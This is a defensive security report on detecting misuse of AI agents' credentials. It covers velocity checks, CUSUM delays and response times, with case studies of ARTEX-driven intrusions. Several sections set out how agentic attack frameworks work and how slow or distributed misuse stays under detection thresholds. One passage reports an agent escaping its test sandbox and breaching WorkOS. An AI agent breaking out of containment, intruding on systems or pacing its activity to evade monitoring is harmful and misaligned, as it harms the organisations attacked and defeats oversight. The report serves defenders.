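The base-rate calculation requires the rate of misuse, which a sign-in log doesn't record. Reviewers can't reliably label the entries by hand either, because a time, an address and a username don't show whether an attacker was behind the sign-in. Herley and Schechter found a way to estimate the share of password-guessing attacks at a large service without labels.

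Their method uses the ratio of failed to successful sign-ins. Legitimate users mistype and forget passwords at a fairly steady rate, so in a large group of them the ratio should be close to a constant, *c*. Guessing attacks nearly always fail. They add many failures and very few successes, which means they can raise the ratio but not noticeably lower it. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the sign-ins into large groups, for example by account, address range or browser version.
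2. Find the group with the lowest ratio of failures to successes. It contains the least attack traffic, so its ratio is the estimate of *c*.
3. In every other group, with *F* failures and *S* successes, estimate the attacker's failures as *F* − *cS*.
4. Divide that by the number of legitimate attempts, *S*(1 + *c*), to get the ratio of bad traffic to good.

For example, suppose the cleanest group has 95,000 successes and 5,000 failures, so *c* is 0.0526. Another group has 95,000 successes and 30,000 failures. Legitimate users account for about 5,000 of those failures, which leaves 25,000 for the attacker. The ratio of bad traffic to good is 25,000 to 100,000, so attacks make up 20% of the group's attempts.

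A group could have the lowest ratio by chance. When grouping by account, Herley and Schechter therefore sort the accounts on one day and measure the groups on later days. If a group's ratio then stays constant for weeks, the group is probably free of attacks.

The clean group also shows how often any feature occurs in legitimate traffic. Subtracting that from the traffic in an attacked group gives the feature's frequency among attacks. In Herley and Schechter's invented example, 97% of an attacker's guesses are among the 100 most common passwords, compared with 0.5% of legitimate users' failures, so such a guess is 194 times as common in attacks. In a group with a bad-to-good ratio of 0.4167, the odds that a request with this feature is malicious are 194 × 0.4167, or about 81 to 1. The odds for an identical request in a group with no attacks are zero.

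The method's results are still accurate for groups with about 10% or more attack traffic, even if the estimated failure rate of legitimate users is nearly 20% too high. When the method is wrong, it tends to treat traffic as legitimate. But Herley and Schechter support this with a sensitivity analysis and made-up numbers, not real sign-in logs. They couldn't measure accuracy directly because they had no labels.

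### When the legitimate users are programs

Herley and Schechter assume that attackers' successful sign-ins are a small fraction of all successful ones. This holds for guessing, where they put the best success rate at about 0.1% per guess, but they exclude attackers who reuse passwords stolen elsewhere. The assumption fails for stolen agent keys because nearly every sign-in with them succeeds.

The method can then use a compromised group as its model of legitimate use, because it selects the group with the lowest ratio of failed to successful sign-ins. If a thief adds 25,000 successful sign-ins to the clean group in the example, that group's ratio falls from 0.0526 to 5,000/120,000, or 0.0417. The method would select that group and then attribute about 1,000 failures to an attacker in an otherwise identical group that nobody had attacked.

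Agents are also unlikely to fail at a steady rate. People make typing errors independently, so the errors average out over a large population. A program with the right secret rarely fails, but once that secret expires, every copy using it fails every time.

Suppose a fleet of agents signs in 100,000 times a day with 100 failures. One stuck agent retrying every second would add 86,400 failures. The method would attribute all of them to an attacker and estimate that 46% of the day's attempts were malicious. Counting only distinct failures would reduce the stuck agent's retries to a single failure.

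Herley and Schechter's method also requires the features of legitimate traffic to change slowly. The consumer agent at the telecom carrier switched almost entirely to a new browser version in 48 hours, which would have made a baseline for browser versions out of date. They say accurate odds also require millions of legitimate users. With a failure rate of 0.1%, even 100,000 independent sign-ins would leave a margin of error of about 20% on that rate, and few organisations have enough agents to reduce it quickly.

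The method might still work for consumer assistants that sign in with people's passwords at a very large website. Herley and Schechter recommend analysing phones separately from computers because people make more errors on touchscreens. A website could treat assistants as another group, provided it can identify them. But the method's assumptions fail too badly for the estimate to be useful to an organisation monitoring its own agents' keys.

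### Are agents easier to predict than people?

Every learned baseline depends on how regular an agent's legitimate behavior is, and security specialists disagree about this. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* that agents are "more predictable in some respects" than people because they follow programmed objectives and constraints. Brian Golumbeck of the consultancy Optiv similarly says in IT Brew that an agent has a defined scope, so the organization should stop it or ask for a decision when it tries to leave that scope.

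The opposing argument is that an agent makes a new plan for each task. Two runs of the same job can use different tools in a different order, and a new model or instruction can suddenly change the pattern. Huang and colleagues partly agree, since they consider it a challenge to tell an agent's legitimate adaptation from a compromise.

Neither side has much evidence. Huang and colleagues base their claim, made in a review of earlier work, on reasoning about how agents operate. Golumbeck and Baker draw on professional experience and give no data. Cequence's figures could support either view. The carrier's traffic was uniform enough for a browser update to expose it, but its volume grew about two-hundredfold in three weeks. Infosecurity Magazine also reports that six new types of agent appeared between 25 September and 7 October, and that one of them, Meta Muse, took action on 51% of its visits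 in its first 30 days.

These totals cover many users, so they mostly reflect how many people adopted an agent and what they asked it to do. Human shoppers also buy more during holiday sales. The totals can't show whether one agent doing one job behaves consistently, which is the point in dispute.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how busy an agent normally is. A researcher could give the same agent the same task 100 times, record the number of requests and the resources it used, and then repeat the test with people and with a newer model. The spread of the counts would matter most, since agents that work in bursts need much higher thresholds than steady ones.

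Both sides may be right about different measurements. An agent that answers customers' questions might make five requests for one customer and 80 for the next, while always using the same two databases, so its list of resources would be a good baseline and its request count a poor one. A nightly backup agent could be the reverse, making a steady number of requests but accessing nearly every resource. The owner can use a few weeks of logs to find the steadier measure, and should set the tighter limit on that one.

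## Fast attacks by AI agents and the time left to respond

A well-chosen limit helps only if the response comes before the attacker finishes. In one 2026 intrusion, an AI agent went from looking for a leaked credential to taking data in five minutes.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes an earlier case. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included collecting credentials and testing where they worked. At the peak of the attack, the AI made thousands of requests, often several a second.

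Anthropic could count the requests from each customer account. Two requests a second would add up to 7,200 in an hour, more than any person could type, but a customer running several legitimate coding agents might come close. The victims couldn't see those requests, but they could have counted how many accounts and systems a single source tried to enter. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated over the next ten days, and banned accounts as it identified them. It did not attribute the discovery to a velocity check.

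### How ARTEX produces bursts

Several of the fast attacks in 2026 used ARTEX, a framework for carrying out attacks with AI agents. A GitHub user named Autumn-27 published it on 26 July for authorised security testing, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). Autumn-27 closed the source code in October, after the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a breach at a South Korean finance company, but more than 12,000 copies already existed.

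@IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* summarises Microsoft's analysis of how the framework operates:

1. A language model breaks the operator's objective into goals that the software can verify.
2. A planner agent reads a shared record of the systems and weaknesses found so far, and issues short tasks.
3. Worker agents carry out the tasks with ordinary security tools and add what they find to the record.
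4. Each addition prompts the planner to issue new tasks, until the agents reach the goal or a set limit.

The workers run in parallel, and when one succeeds, more start immediately on the next stage. Their traffic therefore comes in bursts, which Microsoft considers the most reliable sign of ARTEX. Attackers often change the source address and the reported name of the client software, so a rule that looks for either is easier to defeat than one that looks for bursts.

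Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the framework, including Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise compromise.

### Which attack reached 2,900 attempts a minute

Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (21 October 2026) covers both of Storm-0940's operations, one that guessed passwords and one that used stolen ConnectWise credentials.

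Microsoft used the figure of 2,900 attempts a minute in two ways, as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* shows. It gave the figure in one passage as the pace of attempted sign-ins to more than 2,250 ConnectWise customers and in another as the peak rate of failed password guesses, reached on 11 October. News outlets such as Infosecurity Magazine repeated the first version.

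The measurements fit the password guessing much better.

| | Password guessing | ConnectWise credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 327 accounts at 8 organisations | More than 2,250 customer environments |
| Volume | More than 151,000 failures in five days | More than 200 sign-ins in under four minutes |
| Measured pace | 2,900 a minute at the peak | About 50 a minute |
| Successful sign-ins | None | More than 300 |

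At 2,900 attempts a minute, trying each of the 2,250 environments once would have taken 47 seconds, but Huntress saw the attackers move from one environment to the next every few seconds. The burst of 200 sign-ins fits what Huntress saw, because with four credentials in use it averages one sign-in per credential about every five seconds. At that pace, trying all 2,250 environments would have taken about 45 minutes. The peak of 2,900 a minute therefore almost certainly came from the password guessing, and Microsoft's other passage probably combined the two operations.

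A defender who expected thousands of sign-ins a minute from stolen application credentials would set the velocity limit far too high.

### What the counts caught

The password guessing is the only recorded case here in which a fixed limit clearly worked. Tom's Hardware reports that almost 98% of the attempts were made against locked accounts. If each of the 327 accounts had locked after ten failures, Microsoft's default, the attackers would have had 3,270 guesses before being locked out, or 2.2% of the total. This is close to the reported figure partly by luck, since lockouts expire and allow further guesses, but it suggests that the ordinary lockout blocked most of the attempts.

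The guesses were also spread very unevenly. More than 111,000 of the failures came on 11 October, and 48 accounts had more than 1,000 failures each. At the peak, the average account received about nine guesses a minute, so a limit of ten failures would have taken effect in just over a minute.

No such limit applied to the ConnectWise credentials, because they were valid. The obvious check, counting the customer environments that one application enters in an hour, might not distinguish an attack from a normal night's backups, because ConnectWise Cloud Backup copies data from thousands of customers.

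The address was a better clue, because the ConnectWise sign-ins came from the same range as the password guessing, which had begun on 10 October. Anyone who could see both, as Microsoft could, might have treated even the first successful sign-in from that range as suspicious. The check would have had to keep a record of the range after the guessing stopped.

The attackers' next actions were also conspicuous. On 15 October, Huntress saw an application give itself the most powerful administrator role in one customer's environment. Microsoft's security software has an alert that a single such event triggers. Legitimate applications should almost never do this, so the alert doesn't need a normal rate learned from past activity.

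Huntress found the malicious activity before Microsoft identified who was behind it, according to Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026). By 16 October, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 162 environments. ConnectWise noticed suspicious activity on 15 October and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, found the access to its application identities on 17 October. None of this coverage attributes the detections to a velocity check. In several intrusions, Storm-0940 gained privileged access to the victim's cloud less than three hours after first targeting the victim.

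### From GitHub to Key Vault in five minutes

Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a case that Microsoft disclosed in November, in which an AI agent reached an Azure Key Vault, a store for secrets such as passwords and encryption keys. The agent found an application's client secret in public code on GitHub and used it to sign in to Entra ID as a service principal. Its first batch of requests to the vault failed because they used the wrong API version, but about 28 seconds later it had switched to the right version and succeeded. The agent was taking data five minutes after it began searching GitHub.

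Help Net Security attributes the case to the ARTEX software, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft credited only agentic software in general. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) connects ARTEX with the wider campaign, so its use in this case is likely but not certain, and defenders face the same problem whichever software was used.

A count of sign-ins would probably have been useless, since the agent needed only one valid sign-in to get a token. Two other counts were more promising:

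- **Failed requests.** A settled program rarely uses the wrong interface version, so a batch of these failures is unusual. Storm-3168's agents made the same kind of mistake when they tried to delete databases. A legitimate program can make it too, for example after a faulty update.
- **Distinct secrets read.** An application that normally reads two secrets and suddenly reads twenty has changed its behaviour, however slowly it does so. This count requires Key Vault's own logs, which the customer has to turn on.

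The coverage of this case doesn't credit a velocity check either. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average.

### Other fast cases

Help Net Security reports that Google's researchers described an intrusion that went from one compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. CrowdStrike found that a group it calls VAPOR PANDA used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and confirmed that the attackers got into nine of them and continued their work there. A person still steered the agents at important points.

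An agent can also cause an incident like this without an attacker directing it. In November 2026 WorkOS, which makes software for developers, confirmed that a researcher's agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications and obtained customer data. The researcher was running ARTEX on security benchmarks when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. WorkOS acknowledged that it was slow to detect the unauthorised requests and the data retrieval. Velocity checks can count both, but an internal application that nobody expects outsiders to reach may have no limits on either.

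### Advice from the UK and US agencies

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published advice on agentic offensive frameworks. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* reports that the NCSC found these frameworks "trade stealth for speed". They send heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find, which makes them easier to detect. The NCSC warned that this may change when developers design later frameworks for stealth.

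Infosecurity Magazine lists the NCSC's recommendations. Three of them bear directly on velocity checks:

- Apply rate limits to accounts, API tokens and authenticated sessions, and look for unusual behaviour as well as high volume.
- Keep detailed logs across many kinds of system, so that staff can learn to recognise an attack by agents.
- Limit how quickly anyone can create new accounts.

The first limit also covers requests made with a valid credential, which lockouts do not cover. The third stops an attacker from getting around the other limits by opening new accounts.

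The NCSC also advises organisations to remove useful details from error messages shown to outsiders. The Key Vault case shows why this could help. An agent told only that its request failed has to guess why, and each wrong guess adds to the count of failures. But Microsoft writes Azure's error messages, so Azure customers can apply this advice only to their own services. Vague errors would also make it harder for legitimate agents to correct themselves.

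The US agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks by November, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. CISA advises organisations to improve their detection of automated intrusions, for example by looking for high-volume bursts, to centralise their logs, and to practise their response in advance. Centralised logs would help with an attacker like UNC6426, who moved from GitHub to Amazon's cloud.

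### The attacks that nobody finds

The agencies' advice is based on discovered attacks, and fast, noisy attacks are easier to discover. Suppose there are 100 intrusions, 50 fast and 50 slow, and defenders find 90% of the fast ones but only 10% of the slow ones. They would find 45 fast intrusions and 5 slow ones, so 90% of known intrusions would be fast even though only half of all intrusions were.

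Decoy systems can have the same bias. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's decoys recorded requests from ARTEX agents between 3 October and 5 November. An attacker who touches only a few carefully chosen systems would be much less likely to appear in such data.

Storm-0940's history suggests that the bias is real. Microsoft (2024) described a covert network of compromised devices that guessed passwords and supplied some of them to the group. In about 80% of cases, the network tried each account only once a day. A limit of ten failures would never have affected guessing at that pace. The group's activity in October 2026 was much more conspicuous, but this doesn't show that it has given up the slower method.

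Published times also skew short because reports tend to lead with the fastest intrusion, so five minutes and 15 minutes are closer to records than to typical values. At the other extreme, the thief who stole METR's model key kept using it for about three weeks. Defenders should prepare for both. The short cases show how fast an automatic response has to be, but not how many attacks it would catch.

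### Where the time goes

When a check does notice misuse, the attacker can continue until the response takes effect. The total delay has five parts:

*D* = *d*(log) + *d*(score) + *d*(decide) + *d*(revoke) + *d*(token)

- Log delay is the time before a record of the activity reaches the system that counts it.
- Scoring delay is the time that system takes to count the events and raise an alarm.
- Decision delay is the time before a person or a rule chooses a response.
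- Revocation delay is the time needed to disable the account or credential.
- Token delay is the time for which an access token still works after that.

The last part exists because many services accept an access token without checking with the identity provider. They verify the provider's digital signature and the expiry time, which don't change when the owner disables the account. An attacker who obtained an hour-long token just before the account was disabled could use it for almost another hour. API keys often have a shorter delay, since the service usually looks up the key at each request.

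If the attacker makes *r* requests a minute and the check acts at a threshold of *T* requests, the total number of requests is roughly

*N* = *T* + *rD*

The table applies this to a threshold of 40 and an agent that makes 20 requests a minute with a stolen token. The 48-hour delay is Microsoft's upper limit for its offline detections, and the other delays are plausible assumptions. The last column gives the worst case.

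| Arrangement | Log and scoring | Decision | Revocation and token | Total delay | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline detection, analyst decides | 48 hours | 60 min | 61 min | 50 hours | 60,060 |
| Fast detection, analyst decides | 6 min | 60 min | 61 min | 127 min | 2,580 |
| Fast detection, automatic suspension | 6 min | None | 61 min | 67 min | 1,380 |
| Same, with tokens checked after suspension | 6 min | None | 16 min | 22 min | 480 |
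| Service enforces the limit itself | None | None | None | None | 40 |

Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline "can still take an hour". The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, lists approval chains that need a human signature among the hardest gaps to close. An organisation can shorten this delay without buying anything, by agreeing in advance which agents a night-shift analyst may suspend and which a program may suspend automatically.

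After that, the token's lifetime causes most of the delay. In the third row it accounts for 60 of the 67 minutes, so halving the log and scoring time would save only three minutes. Issuing tokens that last ten minutes would save 50. The agent would then have to sign in at least six times an hour instead of once, so its sign-in baseline would need to change.

The formula assumes that every request does equal harm and that there is always something left to take. An agent that reads 20 secrets a minute would read all the secrets in a 200-secret vault in ten minutes. It would finish under any of the first four arrangements, so replacing the first with the fourth would save none of those secrets. Storm-3168's main deletion run, which lasted about seven minutes, would also have ended before the 22 minutes had passed.

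A faster response still helps after the first theft. Attackers can use stolen secrets to get into other systems, but the owner can replace those secrets before the attacker has tried them all. In the Barracuda intrusion, the attacker spent almost two days moving from one system to the next. A response that took 127 minutes could have interrupted the attack on the first morning.

### Could any response have beaten five minutes?

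The owner of the leaked secret had less than five minutes to respond, because the GitHub search left no trace in the owner's logs and the first visible event was the sign-in. The agent succeeded only about 28 seconds after the failed Key Vault requests.

Offline scoring couldn't have helped in time. Even Microsoft's real-time detections for human users take at least five minutes to appear in its reports.

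Microsoft also addresses the token delay with continuous access evaluation. The identity provider notifies participating services when an account has been disabled or its risk has become high, and those services then reject the account's tokens even if they haven't expired. According to Microsoft's documentation, the notification can take up to 15 minutes to reach a service, which is three times as long as the whole sequence from search to theft. The 16 minutes in the table is based on this figure. The system also needs a trigger, so the time for logging and scoring comes before this delay.

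When Microsoft extended continuous access evaluation to service principals, the extension covered only requests to Microsoft Graph, so a token for Key Vault would have kept working until it expired.

Only a rule that acts on each request as it arrives could have stopped this theft after the sign-in. For example, a limit on distinct secrets could let an application read its usual two and refuse the third. The attacker would still have taken two secrets, and the limit would not have protected a vault that held only two.

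The owner of a leaked secret can have more time to respond before an attack than during it, because the secret can sit in public code for months and the owner can revoke it at any point. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, tested how quickly an agent can find them, according to Help Net Security. The researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave the repository to a version of ARTEX that had no dedicated secrets scanner. In every run in which the agent investigated, it began searching within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine. It also recovered a key that the researchers had added and then deleted in the next change to the code.

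Deleting a leaked secret from the latest version of a file is not enough. According to Infobae, GitHub automatically scans public repositories and alerts owners to secrets it finds, and its documentation advises replacing them immediately. Replacing a secret within an hour of the leak will often be too late to stop an agent that found it sooner, but it will stop all those that find it later.

### Slowing, checking, suspending and revoking

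A response can slow the attacker as well as shorten the delay. The best choice depends on how quickly each option takes effect and how much harm it does when the alarm is false.

| Response | How soon it takes effect | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | At the next request, if the service applies the limit | The work finishes late |
| Ask for fresh proof of identity | Seconds for a program, or as long as a person takes to answer | A pause, and an interruption for the owner |
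| Suspend the account | About a minute, plus any remaining token life | All the agent's work stops until somebody restores it |
| Revoke the credential | About a minute, plus any remaining token life | The owner must issue a new credential and update every copy of the agent |

Slowing the agent is the easiest response to justify on weak evidence. If a service cuts the agent in the earlier example from 20 requests a minute to one, the agent can make only 60 more requests, instead of 1,200, while an analyst spends an hour investigating. A legitimate agent with a backlog of 200 invoices would still finish in a little over three hours. The service should also limit the volume of data, because a single request can retrieve thousands of files.

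Asking for fresh proof of identity works well for people but is harder with agents. Asking for the client secret again achieves nothing if the thief has it. The service could instead require a signature from a private key that never leaves the agent's machine, and a thief with only a copied secret couldn't produce one. A hijacked agent would still pass, because it runs on the machine that holds the key. Asking the owner to approve the activity could catch the hijacking, but an owner who gets several requests a day may start to approve them without looking.

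Suspension stops both the thief and the hijacked agent, at the price of stopping legitimate work. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the chance *p* that the alarm is real, the harm *H* that suspension would prevent, and the cost *C* of suspending a legitimate agent. Suspension is better than doing nothing when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

In the base-rate example from the previous section, 0.9% of alarms were real, or one for every 111 false ones. If a needless suspension costs $100, suspending on every alarm makes sense only when it would prevent more than about $11,100 of harm per real attack. With a second signal, 31% of alarms were real, and the threshold falls to about $220. Slowing an agent might cost only $2 per false alarm, so the threshold for slowing it on the first alarm alone would also be about $220.

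It therefore makes sense to slow an agent automatically on the first alarm and suspend it when a second signal appears. An agent that can delete backups or read a whole vault is an exception, because *H* is large enough to justify suspending it on the first alarm. For an agent that runs a hospital's scheduling, *C* might be so high that a person should decide.

*H* also shrinks as the delay grows. If an attacker will take everything within ten minutes, a suspension that takes effect after 67 minutes prevents only what the attacker would have done after that. An organisation that detects attacks slowly can therefore face all the disruption of its false alarms while getting very little protection.

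Revoking a credential is the hardest decision to reverse. The old credential can't be restored safely, and any copy of the agent that misses the update will fail repeatedly, like the stuck invoice agent. Shutting down a shared service is far more disruptive. ConnectWise took several cloud services offline after finding the unauthorised access, and on 25 October it expected to start reconnecting its partners the next day, IBTimes UK reports. That would be nine days after 17 October. The shutdown was the correct decision, but a false alarm would have disrupted customers about as much.

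When a secret has appeared in public code, though, the owner should revoke it without waiting for an alarm. The secret is already exposed, and the only unknown is whether an attacker has used it yet.

Revoking one credential may not remove an attacker who has added others, as Storm-0940 did. The agent in the Key Vault case took secrets that might give access to other systems. Before turning the agent back on, the owner has to list every credential that the compromised account read, created or changed, and replace or delete each one.

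## Why patient and distributed attackers pass

The responses above all start only after an alarm. If a thief adds only one or two uses an hour to a credential's usual 20, the alarm may take days to go off, and a defender can shorten that delay only by accepting more false alarms. A thief who holds many credentials can also do a lot of damage while the count on each one barely changes.

### How long one credential can hide misuse

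CUSUM, the running score described earlier, suits this problem because it adds up small increases that last. Three quantities determine how long it takes to raise an alarm:

- λ₀ is the credential's normal rate of use, here 20 uses an hour.
- λ₁ is the rate during the misuse, including both the agent's uses and the thief's.
- γ is the average time between false alarms, here one year, or 8,760 hours.

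Each hour's count *x* changes the score by *x* × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀), when the score is in units of log-likelihood. During the misuse, *x* averages λ₁, so the score rises each hour by an average of

*D* = λ₁ × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀)

Statisticians call *D* the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much evidence one hour of counts gives for the higher rate. Lorden's guarantee says that a threshold of ln(γ) keeps false alarms at least γ apart on average. A score that rises by *D* an hour reaches that threshold after about

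delay = ln(γ)/*D*

For one false alarm a year, ln(γ) is 9.08.

| Extra uses an hour | *D* | Delay | Extra uses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.73 | 1.2 hours | 23 |
| 2 | 0.097 | 94 hours | 188 |
| 1 | 0.025 | 369 hours | 369 |

When the excess λ₁ − λ₀ is small, *D* is close to (λ₁ − λ₀)²/(2λ₀). Halving the excess therefore makes the delay about four times as long, and the thief, at half the rate, gets about twice as many uses before the alarm.

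A different kind of check would not do much better. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, reports Lorden's proof that no check has a shorter worst-case detection delay than CUSUM as false alarms become very rare. The worst case is taken over every possible starting time for the change and every history before it.

The formula assumes false alarms somewhat rarer than one a year, and it exaggerates the delay when the excess is small. With one extra use an hour, a threshold of ln(γ) would give several decades between false alarms, so the defender can set a lower one. A closer approximation, with the threshold tuned to one false alarm a year, gives a delay of about 59 hours for two extra uses an hour and about 180 hours for one. The slower thief still gets more uses, about 180 compared with 118.

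The defender could also accept more false alarms in exchange for faster detection. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates this trade-off with simulated data that change at the 500th sample. CUSUM raises the alarm 60 samples after the change, but a more sensitive setting would have raised a false alarm at sample 112. In the example of two extra uses an hour, allowing a false alarm every month instead of every year cuts the tuned delay from 59 hours to about 34. An organisation with 1,000 such agents would then get 33 false alarms a day instead of about three.

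These figures assume the defender knows the normal rate exactly, has set the check for the thief's actual rate, and is watching an agent whose uses follow a Poisson distribution, so real delays will usually be longer.

### Why busy credentials hide more

Normal hourly use of a busy credential varies more, so the same amount of misuse is harder to detect. The table shows how long two extra uses an hour would take to trigger an alarm at three normal rates of use.

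| Normal uses an hour | Delay from ln(γ)/*D* | Delay with a tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 | 94 hours | 59 hours |
| 200 | 911 hours | 355 hours |

Bursts have the same effect. The bursty agent in the earlier example averaged 20 sign-ins an hour with a variance of 200, the same variance as a steady agent that averages 200. Misuse of either agent would take about the same time to detect.

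Storm-3168 explored slowly through one service principal, at about 19 operations an hour for 15.5 hours. How quickly a velocity check could have caught this depends on the account's normal rate. If the account normally made a steady 20 requests an hour, CUSUM would have caught the attacker in one or two hours. If it normally made 2,000 an hour, even the tuned check would have needed about 63 hours. Microsoft has not published the normal rate, so nobody outside the company can tell which figure is closer.

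This is another reason to count rare events separately, since twenty extra reads of secrets would stand out on an account where twenty extra requests would not.

### How much misuse fits into a month

A defender might prefer to add up a whole month's uses and check the total once. Over *T* hours, a credential with a normal rate of λ₀ has an average of λ₀*T* uses. If the uses follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of that total is

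√(λ₀*T*)

A credential that averages 20 uses an hour averages 14,400 uses over a 720-hour month, with a standard deviation of 120. A month with far fewer than 120 extra uses would look ordinary.

Suppose the defender sets the limit at about 14,680, which a legitimate agent exceeds in 1% of months.

| Extra uses in the month | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 12 | 1.3% |
| 120 | 9% |
| 360 | 75% |
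| 480 | 95% |

The alarm is hardly more likely with 12 extra uses than with none. A more sophisticated analysis of the same counts wouldn't help much, because the total already contains all the information about a steady Poisson rate. Clustered extra uses would be easier to find, but only with a shorter window.

A longer period helps the defender, though slowly. Over four months the standard deviation doubles to 240 while the time quadruples, which halves the hourly rate of misuse that can go undetected, but the thief may have finished by then.

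Like a fixed limit, this restricts only the number of uses and not the harm that each one does.

### Adding up the counts across credentials

A thief with 100 credentials might make one extra request an hour on each. If each credential normally has 20 uses an hour, a separate check on each would take about 369 hours to detect the misuse, by the simple formula.

A check on the combined count would be much faster. The normal total is 2,000 an hour and the thief adds 100. Because the evidence from the credentials adds up, *D* is 100 times as large and the delay falls to 3.7 hours. The thief gets 369 uses, the same as with a single credential. The combined check also gives one false alarm a year instead of the 100 that separate checks would give.

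This advantage depends on combining the right credentials. If the thief has only 10 of the 100, the combined excess is 10 uses an hour on a normal total of 2,000, and the formula gives a delay of 364 hours, because the other 90 credentials add variation but no evidence of misuse. A defender who knew that those ten had been stored on one compromised machine could watch them together and cut the delay to 37 hours.

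The credentials may also belong to different organisations, in which case only a service provider that they all use can add up the counts.

### Distributed password guessing at a laboratory

The best-documented tests of counting across accounts come from human logins. In *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, Javed and Paxson (2013) studied eight years of remote logins to servers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covering 12.9 million attempts and 4,364 users.

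They first removed every address that failed at least 20 times in an hour on one server without succeeding, because an ordinary limit catches those. In the attacks they went on to find, each attacking machine averaged only about two attempts an hour on each server it tried. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide all password logins at the laboratory into groups of 100 and count the failures in each group.
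2. Learn how that count varies when there is no attack. Legitimate users averaged 7 failures per 100 logins, with a standard deviation of 4.24.
3. Run CUSUM on the counts to detect a lasting increase of about 10 failures per group.
4. After an alarm, look for addresses that tried the same servers or usernames, since those are probably working together.

Counting per 100 logins works better here than counting per hour. A quiet hour with 2 failures in 4 logins has the same failure rate as a busy one with 25 in 50, but it is much weaker evidence of an attack. A fast attack also fills each group of 100 quickly, so the check can run before the hour ends.

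Javed and Paxson calculated how the CUSUM threshold affects false alarms and delay, both measured in groups of 100 logins.

| Threshold | Average gap between false alarms | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 groups | 3 groups |
| 20 | 3,720 groups | 5 groups |
| 30 | 99,548 groups | 7 groups |
| 40 | 2,643,440 groups | 9 groups |

Each increase of ten in the threshold makes false alarms about 26 times rarer but adds only two groups to the delay. This fits ln(γ)/*D*, in which the delay grows with the logarithm of the gap between false alarms. The laboratory handled about five groups a day, so the threshold of 20 that Javed and Paxson chose implies about one false alarm every two years and a typical delay of one day. Javed and Paxson write that the rate is two false alarms a year, which doesn't match their table.

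The detector flagged 99 periods as distributed attacks, but nine were false alarms. The other 90 belonged to 35 campaigns involving 9,306 attacking machines. In one campaign in 2009, 1,734 machines guessed passwords on five of the laboratory's servers, and each made fewer than six attempts an hour. Attackers broke in during two of the campaigns, and the laboratory had apparently not noticed one of the break-ins.

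Javed and Paxson calculated that an attacker could also evade this check while averaging up to 45 guesses a day across the whole laboratory. That rate severely restricts someone guessing passwords, who may need thousands of attempts.

### Slow and scattered attacks on two universities

*Araña* (Islam, Bohuk and colleagues, 2023) searched for attacks among more than 34 million login requests at two American universities. An earlier analysis of the same data, which flagged only addresses that flooded the login service, had found three attacks.

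Araña groups login requests by address and day. It discards groups in which most logins succeeded, then clusters the rest by similarity in features such as timing, client software and the share of passwords found in known data breaches. Analysts examine the most suspicious clusters by hand. Islam and colleagues identified 29 attack clusters this way, in which attackers had found the correct passwords of 1,157 users. That figure includes accounts where a second login step may still have kept the attacker out.

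Two of the clusters are good examples of patience and distribution.

| | Slow attack | Distributed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses | 1 | 843 |
| Login requests | 13,289 | 10,535 |
| Usernames tried | 8,192 | 7,771 |
| Duration | 15 days within two months | 23 hours |
| Correct passwords found | 501 | 258 |

The slow attack sent about one request a minute. It averaged fewer than two guesses per username, so a per-account limit on failures would not have affected it. In the distributed attack, each address sent about 12 requests, which a per-address limit would probably have allowed.

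Islam and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many of these accounts the universities' security staff had already found. The highest figures are 163 of the 501 and 74 of the 258, so the staff missed at least two-thirds in each case.

The slow attack was less stealthy than its pace suggests. It averaged almost 900 requests a day from one address, and a daily count of the usernames tried from that address should have revealed it. However, the attacker used an old Microsoft email login that had no rate limit and did not support a second login step, and requests through it appeared to come from Microsoft's own addresses. The attack therefore succeeded at least partly because this login was badly protected.

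Araña also worked on stored records. The clustering took less than half an hour, but Islam and colleagues left real-time detection and resistance to adaptive attackers for future work.

### Why these methods miss stolen keys

Both studies found attackers through their failed logins. Javed and Paxson treated a login as harmless if the same user had previously logged in successfully from the same address, and they explicitly left stolen credentials out of scope. Araña keeps only groups of requests with a failure rate of roughly 80% or more. This filter dropped one address from an attack that the earlier manual analysis had found, because only 67% of the address's 16,035 requests had failed. A thief with a working API key may produce no failures for either method to detect.

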